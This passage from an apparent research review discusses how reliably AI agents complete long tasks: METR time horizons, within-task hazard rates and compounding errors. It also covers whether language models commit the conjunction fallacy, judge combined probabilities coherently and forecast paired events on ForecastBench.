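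*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful. A long time horizon on coding tasks is therefore poor evidence of how well models do on long tasks whose results can't be checked automatically.

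The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the choice of curve. The fitted curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on those tasks make the whole curve flatter. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

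Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's horizon, but an agent would need its own horizon to estimate its chances of success.

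### Does the failure rate change during a task?

The simplest explanation of a time horizon is the formula at the start of this section, applied to minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of work a human would need. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, about 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

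Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall. The curve is P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^c), where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and c is the shape. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a falling one. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, constant and falling hazards lead to quite different predictions.

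| | Constant hazard (shape 1) | Falling hazard (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row is especially uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

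Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that none of these curves can show a hazard falling during a task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a 95% chance of surviving each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The hazard computed from the curve would fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant within every task.

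| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours | 90% | 25% | 57.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 hours | 81% | 6% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 0.4% | 33.4% | 6.6% |

The apparent failure rate falls by three quarters because almost all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that if tasks share one pattern of hazard but differ in overall difficulty, any within-task shape of at least β can produce exactly the same METR curve. So when β is below 1, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. β is below 1 when a model's published 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth.

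### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice gives some of the missing information. In the example above, two runs of an easy one-hour task both succeed about 90% of the time, and two runs of a hard one both succeed 25% of the time. The average is 57.6%, which is also the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task. The two rates always match when hazards are constant, because getting through one hour twice is then as hard as getting through two hours once. A single two-hour run is harder than two one-hour runs if the hazard rises during a task, and easier if it falls.

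Agent evaluators use pass^k to mean the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. Averaged over a set of tasks, pass^k is usually higher than the average single-run success rate raised to the power k, because that calculation treats every task as equally difficult, while real successes cluster on the easier ones. In the example, 0.725² is 52.6%, five points below the true figure for two runs. If runs of each task are independent, the two numbers match only when every task has the same chance of success. Faults shared by runs launched together, such as a broken server, can widen the difference.

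METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each of the mixed tasks was 50%, its average success rate was 50% and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was about 33%. Raising the average success rate to the eighth power gives only 0.4%. Several successes on a task are therefore good evidence that an agent will succeed on that task again, but much weaker evidence that it will succeed on a different task of the same length.

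Zhao used repeated runs to re-examine METR's data. In an earlier analysis he discusses, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single success. Constant hazards would make it four times shorter, so this points to rising hazards. Zhao himself found no evidence of falling hazards in any of the analyses he counted. For all five leading models in METR's first dataset, the 95% intervals included only rising hazards. Results from the newer dataset are less clear. When he compared only runs launched at separate times, three of five leading models had such intervals, but none of ten did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The evidence undermines Ord's 2026 conclusion but doesn't firmly establish the opposite.

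### Steps become harder when the task is longer

Even repeated runs show what happens inside a task only if its early steps are as hard as they would be if they made up the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. It could fail if, for example, longer tasks have more files to read, making even the first step harder. METR's data can't be used to distinguish this from a hazard that rises as the agent works, because in both cases agents fail more often on long tasks. Zhao proves that final outcomes can contradict the assumption only in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks. Otherwise, some model that satisfies the assumption fits the outcomes exactly, whatever happened during the runs.

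Testing the assumption requires giving an agent the same problem at two lengths and checking its work at the same point in both. Zhao did this in four preregistered experiments. Each problem gave a single-digit starting number and two lists of coefficients. At every step, the model multiplied the current number by one coefficient and added another to get the next number. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to the 24-step version. Each experiment had 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length. Three experiments used the open model Qwen3-8B, and the fourth used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps. Both models could reason before answering.

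| Experiment | Steps in each version | Loss of accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Second, Qwen3-8B, same sampling settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Second, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Third, Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
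| Fourth, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the first experiment, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the problem ended there, but only 573 did when it continued to step 48. The additional failures were concentrated late in those 24 steps. In the second experiment, which used recommended settings, 1.8% of the runs that were correct through step 18 failed during steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

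To find the cause, the third experiment varied the length of the lists separately from the number of answers requested. For Qwen3-8B, longer lists accounted for 11.5 points of lost accuracy, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more answers had little clear effect. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half the loss, and asking for more answers also lowered accuracy. Zhao could not tell whether longer lists lowered accuracy because the models had trouble finding the right entry or because their reasoning also got longer.

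When he gave Qwen3-8B the correct number after step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to about the level of a short problem. In practice, someone or something would have to verify the intermediate result. The experiments cover one artificial task and two fairly small models, neither working as an agent, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But they show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when only a modest amount of material is added.

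Accuracy on each step can fall as a task gets longer even when the steps don't depend on one another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several unrelated ones in the same prompt. When Claude Opus 5 answered ten graduate-level science questions together, its accuracy on each question was about seven percentage points lower than when it answered them one at a time. The researchers measured single-question accuracy in new runs, so the drop was not just the result of selecting questions the model had answered correctly by luck. If accuracy on each question fell from 100% to 93% and errors were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be 48%.

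They trace the loss to models spending fewer tokens reasoning about each question as a prompt contains more questions, even when there is plenty of room. Typically, the amount per question was proportional to the number of questions raised to the power −0.54, so each of ten questions got about 29% as much reasoning as it would alone. Models still answered easy questions correctly, but often failed those that needed long reasoning. There was no comparable loss on two sets of questions that required little reasoning, and almost none on Lin and colleagues' chains of four school maths problems.

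However, less reasoning per step does not explain all of Zhao's results. On the dependent chain, the model wrote more per step in the longer version and still did worse. When he replaced the chain with unrelated calculations, accuracy on the first 24 fell by 3.6 points and the model wrote slightly less per calculation, as Li and colleagues would predict.

### Estimating a long task from short ones

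An agent's record on short tasks must be very long to give a useful estimate of its success on a long plan. If an agent has completed 100 similar steps without a failure, its true error rate per step could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. If steps fail independently, its chance of completing a 50-step plan could be anywhere from 22% to nearly 100%.

Knowing an agent's exact success rate at one task length doesn't determine how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes exactly 90% of half-hour tasks and now faces an eight-hour task, which is sixteen times as long. Three curves that match the half-hour rate exactly give different chances of success on the longer task. A constant hazard gives 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, the Weibull curve with shape 0.6 gives 57%, and METR's curve with β equal to 0.6 gives 63%.

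The right figure depends partly on what the agent knows about the task. If the task consists of sixteen independent half-hour parts, each with a 90% chance of success, and failures are final, 19% is correct. The higher figures could be right for the average eight-hour task if the 90% is an average over tasks the agent nearly always completes and tasks it nearly always fails. Running one part of the task several times would help the agent find out which kind it faces. Li and colleagues varied the number of questions and found that each model lost accuracy on largely the same ones, but that these differed between models. An agent should therefore use its own record rather than another model's.

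Those trial runs would still not show how well the agent will do the part within the full task. Longer inputs and reduced reasoning could make it do worse, while chances to fix mistakes could make it do better, and there is no general rule for which effect will be larger. The trial runs are a better guide if the agent can verify each intermediate result and start the next part with only the information that part needs, as Zhao's restarted problems suggest. Without such checks, the agent needs results from complete tasks of similar length and kind.

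## Do language models judge "A and B" to be less likely than A?

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a short description of a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* that 85% of the participants chose the second option. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first, and choosing it is a conjunction fallacy.

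Ten years earlier, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had found a related error using bets on marbles. People overestimated the chance that every draw in a series would succeed and underestimated the chance that at least one would. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning that bet was only 48% (0.9⁷). They also preferred the even bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which happens 52% of the time.

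Bar-Hillel's bets resemble a plan more closely than the Linda problem does. They also show that someone can overrate a chain of events without breaking the conjunction rule. The rule requires only that the probability of seven red draws not exceed that of one red draw from the same bag, which is 90%. The bets don't show how large the error was, because someone who put the seven draws at 51% would have made the same choice as someone who put them at 85%.

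### Why people make the mistake

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the conjunction fallacy, and these lead to different predictions about long plans. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to representativeness, or judging probability by how closely something matches a stereotype. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the extra detail makes the option fit her better, even though it also makes it less likely.

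People might instead average the probabilities of the two parts. Someone who gives Linda a 5% chance of being a bank teller and an 85% chance of being a feminist might give her a 45% chance of being both, when the correct answer can be at most 5%.

People may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist" when it appears next to an option about a feminist bank teller. On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller is not a mistake. This probably explains some of the answers, but *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) cites several experiments in which the fallacy persisted after researchers changed the wording to prevent such misunderstandings.

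Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do follow probability theory, but with random errors. In their model, someone estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. Each case has a small chance d of being misread, so that a "yes" counts as a "no" or the reverse. If the correct probability is P, the average estimate is

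(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

When d is 10%, a probability of 5% is estimated at 14% on average and one of 95% at 86%, while 50% stays the same. Random errors therefore systematically bias estimates towards 50%. They also produce some conjunction fallacies, because when "A and B" is nearly as probable as A, random errors will often make its estimate higher than the estimate for A.

However, this kind of noise doesn't change which event has the higher average estimate. The conjunction should therefore be rated more likely in at most half of comparisons, so such noise alone cannot explain an 85% error rate on the Linda problem.

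### Passing a famous test

An early version of ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, failed the Linda problem too. It consistently chose the feminist bank teller when Suri and colleagues tested it. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT gave the right answer. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback had corrected it, so they wrote a new problem.

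The new problem described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in the corner of a café. GPT-3.5 had to choose between "she is an artist" and "she is an artist who likes to read". It chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 human participants. Someone reading in a café probably likes to read, so the two options are almost equally probable and the error is milder than it may seem. But GPT-3.5's explanations gave no sign that it knew the rule. They usually listed the details that matched the scene, much as one would expect if it were judging by representativeness. All ten people who chose "artist" explained that the other option was a conjunction, but GPT-3.5 did not mention this in the one trial where it chose "artist".

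Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested whether models' answers depended on wording that should not matter. They wrote pairs of problems with the same logic but different wording, gave them to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and counted how often a model solved only one problem in a pair. If the wording made no difference, models should solve only the first version about as often as they solve only the second.

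One set of problems changed the extra detail in the conjunction. In one example, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The options are that he works in law enforcement, or that he works in law enforcement and participates in cultural preservation organisations. Models did better when the researchers replaced the second activity with something unrelated, such as learning the ukulele. Models were more likely to make mistakes when a problem named a celebrity, such as when a tour was by Taylor Swift rather than by someone called Lauren.

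Jiang and colleagues showed each model the Linda problem with its correct answer as an example before asking a new question. When they rewrote the example to be about someone called Bob, all the models did worse on the same questions. The researchers conclude that the models relied on familiar words and were not yet genuine reasoners.

The results show that wording mattered, but not that the models were unable to apply the rule. People who know the rule also find some details more tempting than others. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between competence and performance in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, noting that a model may fail because of the question's wording or the way its answer was measured.

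A correct answer can also be misleading. The Linda problem appears in many psychology textbooks, so models have probably seen it many times in training. A model will choose "bank teller" whether it has memorised the answer or applies the conjunction rule, and distinguishing the two requires an unfamiliar problem.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made this kind of test from 97 famous logic and maths puzzles. They made each puzzle trivial by changing a few words or numbers, and called the results "unpuzzles". One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all become the same colour, and proving that they can't takes a clever argument. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each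 purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, which leaves all the chameleons maroon.

For 64 of the unpuzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who changed teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Famous puzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Unpuzzle (64) | Unpuzzle in a new setting (64) |
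|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 87 | 60 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 | 75 | 80 |

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the harder original puzzles. Malek and colleagues also tested nine models on rewritten unpuzzles that kept the same logic but no longer looked like the famous puzzles. All nine did better on these, so the familiar wording must have caused some of the errors. On 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, o1 gave nearly the original puzzle's solution and got the answer wrong. The drop from the originals to the unpuzzles was smaller for newer models, and all of these models are now more than a year old. The results show that memory of a famous problem can interfere with a model's reasoning, but they don't show that this happens in conjunction problems.

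A test from October 2026 comes closer to showing that. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a model that TypeSafe sells for making fast decisions inside other software. Jev chooses from a list of options and gives a probability for each, but doesn't write text. The researchers gave it the original conjunction problem and an edited version. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Unlike in the unpuzzles, the edit did not change which answer was right.

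Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 trials and the edited version incorrectly in all 500. It was confident both times, giving the correct option an average probability of 90% on the original and 2.5% on the edited version. Random noise cannot explain an error this consistent, but the trials covered only one edited problem, so the researchers wrote 30 more and ran each 500 times.

Jev was wrong in 54% of these 15,000 trials. It got eleven of the problems right every time and nine wrong every time. It was right more often when the conjunction came second (52%) than when it came first (40%), and in two problems changing the order of the options moved its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

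Imperatrice and colleagues say that Jev's different results on the original and edited problems do not establish that it had memorised the original. It got eleven new problems right every time, which suggests that memory is at most part of the explanation. Either way, anyone who had tested Jev only on the original would have thought it followed the conjunction rule perfectly.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

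A model's choice between two options shows which one it judges more probable, but not by how much. Jev's probabilities don't show this either, because they describe how likely each option is to be the right answer to the question. To see how a model combines uncertain events, researchers need to ask it for the probability of each event and of all of them together.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society. For a pair such as "rainy" and "cold", they asked separately for the probability of each, of both, of at least one, and of each without the other. They then checked the answers using identities, which are combinations of probabilities that must always add up to zero. One of them is

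P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the days that are both rainy and cold twice, so subtracting their probability once gives the probability of "rainy or cold". Suppose a model gives 50% for rainy, 40% for cold, 30% for both and 70% for at least one. These answers are incoherent because 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.7 is −0.1 rather than 0. Given the first three answers, the probability of "rainy or cold" should be 60%. The answers still satisfy the conjunction rule, since 30% is less than both 40% and 50%, so the identity can reveal errors that the conjunction rule does not.

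The total can also be zero when a model's answers break the rule, as when it gives 5% for A, 60% for B, 10% for both and 55% for at least one. A model that answered 50% to everything would also get a total of zero. For this reason, Zhu and Griffiths used several identities that respond differently to bias.

If every estimate follows Costello and Watts's formula, each probability that the identity adds raises the total by d, and each one that it subtracts lowers the total by d. The errors cancel only when the identity adds as many probabilities as it subtracts. The table shows the average totals that the formula predicts when d is 0.1, and the totals for a model that always answers 50%.

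| Identity, which should equal zero | Total with noise | Total if every answer is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0 |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 0.2 | 1 |

People's answers follow the noise pattern. The totals from their answers are close to zero on average for balanced identities, positive for identities with one extra added term, and about twice as large for those with two. Zhu and Griffiths found the same relationship in all four models, with smaller errors in the larger models. The models' answers to a repeated question also varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as people's answers do.

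The researchers compared the noise explanation with another model of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that someone imagines a few cases and combines them with a prior expectation that leans towards 50%. With N imagined cases and a prior of strength β, the average estimate for an event of probability P is

(N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

If N is 8 and β is 1, the estimate is 0.8P + 0.1, the same as Costello and Watts's formula gives when d is 0.1. Average answers therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because learning to predict the next word can be described mathematically as a form of Bayesian inference. That is a reasonable argument about how the models might work, but the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

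### GPT-5 compared with people

All four of those models are several generations old. Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, using questions that Huang and colleagues had asked Americans shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. The questions were about the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win certain states and combinations of states.

The researchers matched 553 of the participants with one GPT-5 run each, telling the model to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state. In each run, GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions, with instructions to give first impressions and to assume the election result was unknown. To imitate human memory, the researchers let it see only its last seven questions and answers. The comparison covers 43,134 estimates from GPT-5.

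| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of "A and B" that exceeded A or B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that exceeded both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| Judgments of "A or B" that were below A or B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average error in the sum of P(A) and P(not A) | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.00108 |

GPT-5 was more coherent than people on every measure, and this does not seem to be because it knew the 2020 result. When the researchers used 100 of the same profiles to ask about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028, GPT-5's rate of conjunction fallacies was even lower, at 12.9%.

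However, the near-perfect sums of P(A) and P(not A) may be partly due to the study's design. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5 could still see its answer for Trump in Ohio when it gave one for Biden, or the reverse, and could subtract the earlier answer from 100. It could no longer see those answers when it reached most of the questions about two states, which may have caused some of its conjunction fallacies. The researchers did not test other memory lengths.

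Many of GPT-5's fallacies may also have been small, because the researchers counted any answer above the probability of the less likely state. Their figures imply that GPT-5 gave Trump about a 92% chance in Montana and a 34% chance in Nevada. If Trump won Nevada, he would almost certainly win Montana too, so the probability that he wins both is only slightly below 34%. An answer of 35% would count as a conjunction fallacy. To exceed both single-state probabilities, GPT-5 would have had to answer more than 92%, so it isn't surprising that this almost never happened.

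Imannezhad and colleagues suggest a more unusual explanation, based on models that use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe human judgment. One such model allows "A and B" to be judged more probable than the less likely of the two events, but never more probable than both. It also predicts that conjunction fallacies will occur together with disjunction fallacies, in which "A or B" is judged less probable than one of its parts. The correlation between the rates of the two fallacies was 0.97 across the GPT-5 runs, but only 0.03 across people. The researchers acknowledge that the GPT-5 correlation could result from the model making so few errors.

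There is also a simpler explanation. Rearranging Zhu and Griffiths's first identity gives

P(A and B) − P(A) = P(B) − P(A or B)

If a model's estimates satisfy this identity, then whenever it rates "A and B" above A, it rates "A or B" below B by the same amount. A model that calculated "A or B" from its other estimates would therefore make both mistakes together, without any quantum mechanism. This would explain why GPT-5's rates for the two fallacies, 18.8% and 18.7%, were almost identical.

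The last row of the table is better evidence about compounding than the fallacy rates are. Two states can go to the two candidates in four ways, and the probabilities of those four results must add up to 100%. People's totals were off by 125 percentage points on average, which is only possible if many were above 200%, so people greatly overrated combinations of events. GPT-5's totals were almost exactly right, so it had no general tendency to overrate them. It could still have overrated one combination and underrated the others, as an agent that is too optimistic about its plan would.

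### Coherence in newer models

Li and colleagues, whose tests of the open model Qwen3.8-27B were described earlier, also tested Jev. They checked whether its probabilities followed the general rule that a statement cannot be more probable than one it implies. The conjunction rule is a special case, because "A and B" implies A, but they did not ask about conjunctions directly.

Their 160 items each had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For instance, a text might support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. A text that supports a claim does not contradict it, so "supports" can't be more probable than "does not contradict". Jev broke this rule by more than five percentage points in 8.4% of checks. Qwen, measured by token probabilities, did so in 14.5%.

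Jev was also more coherent about negation. The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to one, and Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, about half the error of Qwen's stated probabilities. Repeating the questions showed that random variation would account for only about 0.013 of Jev's error. Based on its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 cases on the same questions.

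Costello and Watts's noise formula also predicts that the separate probabilities of the three labels will add up to 1 + d on average. Jev's added up to 1.14, which implies that d is 0.14. With that value, the formula correctly predicts the average probability Jev gave to statements of the form "the label is either X or Y", which was 62%. But Jev gave 67% to "the label is not Z", which means the same thing. Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71, which no positive amount of noise can produce, while its stated probabilities added up to about 1.03. Noise therefore describes only some of these errors, and the direction of the bias can depend on how researchers obtain the probability.

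The most recent models do well on Potash's test of the law of total probability, which compares direct answers with weighted averages of component answers. The small average errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on that test, together with the GPT-5 results, suggest that the best models are now much more coherent than those that failed the early conjunction tests. Jev's failures show that this improvement doesn't extend to every model people use to make decisions.

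### From two events to twenty steps

The conjunction rule is only a weak constraint on estimates for a long plan. For the earlier plan of twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to succeed, it requires only that the estimate be no higher than 95%, while the correct figure is 36%. The explanations for the conjunction fallacy imply very different estimates within that limit.

| How the estimate arises | Stated for each step | Stated for the plan |
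|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the step probabilities | 95% | 36% |
| Applying the noise formula, with d at 10%, to the correct values | 86% | 39% |
| Subtracting one percentage point for each step after the first | 95% | 76% |
| Averaging the steps | 95% | 95% |

All of these estimates obey the conjunction rule. The third row, which does not come from any of the explanations, shows how a model could lower its estimate with every added step, as the rule seems to require, and still be wrong by 40 points.

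Noise causes only a small error here because 36% is fairly close to the middle of the scale. The error is larger for plans that are very unlikely to succeed. With a hundred of these steps, the correct probability is 0.6%, but the noise formula gives about 10%. Averaging is much worse, since it gives 95% however many steps there are. But if people make the conjunction fallacy only because they misunderstand the shorter option, there is no reason to expect them to misjudge plans, as long as they know that every step has to succeed.

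Representativeness suggests that a detailed plan could seem more likely to succeed because each step makes sense given the goal, though it doesn't predict a particular probability. The models Jiang and colleagues tested made more mistakes when the extra detail fitted the story, and the steps of a sensible plan nearly always fit. None of these experiments asked models to judge plans, so they give only a reason to suspect that models make the same mistake with plans.

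The rate of conjunction fallacies is a poor guide to how badly a model will misjudge a plan. GPT-5's answer of 35% where the limit was 34% would count as a fallacy, although the error is harmless, while an estimate of 76% for the twenty-step plan would not. A model could even pass a test made of plans like this by averaging the steps' probabilities.

Including one weak step would expose this averaging. If one of the twenty steps has a 50% chance of success, the average is still 93%, which breaks the conjunction rule because a plan cannot be more likely to succeed than its weakest step. To find smaller errors, researchers need plans whose chance of success they can calculate, as Bar-Hillel could with her marbles, or enough real attempts to measure how often the plans succeed.

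## Are models' forecasts of combined real-world events accurate?

Unlike most laboratory conjunction tests, forecasting questions have outcomes, so researchers can score the accuracy of a forecast of "A and B" once they know whether both events happened. A test of coherence measures only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Models also can't have memorised the answers to questions about the future, and there are enough of these questions to measure accuracy over thousands of forecasts.

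These questions are still an imperfect stand-in for plans. Most combine only two events, whereas a long plan might have twenty steps. The model also does not carry out the events it forecasts, so the questions test how well it judges joint probabilities but not how well it judges its own abilities.

### Pairs of events on ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with 1,000 new questions every two weeks. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated records, such as share prices or counts of protests. Half of the questions are about single events. The other half are combination questions, each of which pairs two of the single events from the same source. Models forecast all four possible results: both events happen, only the first does, only the second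 does, or neither does.

The pairs vary in how closely the events are related. Karger and colleagues give the example of the US stock market reaching a record high and Spain winning the next World Cup, which are probably independent. A record high and a US recession are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong probability of both happening.

The first round tested 17 models, all now at least two years old. It compared them with 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

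| | Single events only | With combinations included |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| General public | 0.121 | 0.096 |
| Best model | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.130 (GPT-4o) |

Including combinations doubled the gap between superforecasters and the best model, from 0.026 to 0.054. It should have improved (lowered) everyone's score, because combinations are easier to score well on. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 on a single event by answering 50%, and 0.1875 on a combination by giving each of the four results a 25% chance, since exactly one of them occurs. The superforecasters' score improved by about a fifth, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 0.133 on single events to 0.130 with combinations included.

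However, because expert time is expensive, Karger and colleagues asked people, including superforecasters, only about single events and calculated their combination forecasts by assuming independence. They point out that this underestimates human accuracy, since a person could have allowed for related events. The underestimate is probably small for most pairs. In the earlier example of two steps with 90% chances and a correlation of 0.5, assuming independence gives 81% instead of the true 85.5%, which adds only 0.002 to the expected Brier score.

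The calculation also helped the superforecasters, because they never had to judge conjunctions themselves. If asked directly, they might have made the mistakes that psychologists have found in the laboratory. The 0.076 therefore measures the accuracy of good single-event forecasts multiplied by a computer, whereas the models had to both forecast the events and combine the probabilities. A fairer test of how well models combine probabilities would compare each model's direct answers with the products of its own single-event forecasts.

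### Did the models overrate combinations?

A worse Brier score does not show which way the models were wrong. Suppose one model gives each of the four results a 40% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. The first greatly overrates combinations and the second greatly underrates them, but both score 0.21. If a model gives the same probability c to all four, its score is

0.1875 + (c − 0.25)²

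which is the same for errors in either direction. The mean forecast would reveal the direction. Since one result in four always occurs, a model whose forecasts for the four average more than 25% is overrating combinations in general. Karger and colleagues' main results don't include this figure.

Models seem to have combined events better when someone had supplied good probabilities for the parts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given the platforms' own crowd forecasts, scored 0.107 on market questions about single events and 0.078 on the full set of market questions, which included combinations. Lower scores are better, and one would expect this improvement. On dataset questions, its score worsened from 0.138 to 0.169. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The comparison is rough because the single-event scores come from a smaller sample.

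*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect hint about direction. It tests whether two weaker models can together beat a stronger one, using ForecastBench forecasts made between July 2024 and June 2026. The data include combination questions, but the paper doesn't score them separately. One of its methods takes a weighted sum of the models' forecasts, using the weights that give the best Brier score on past questions. The weights don't have to add up to one.

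The weights were 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4o, so when both models gave an event a 60% chance, the combined forecast was only 40%. In nine of the 16 groups of models, the best pairs had weights that added up to between 0.66 and 0.80. Most of those groups consisted of older models. In the other seven groups, the totals were between 0.99 and 1.06.

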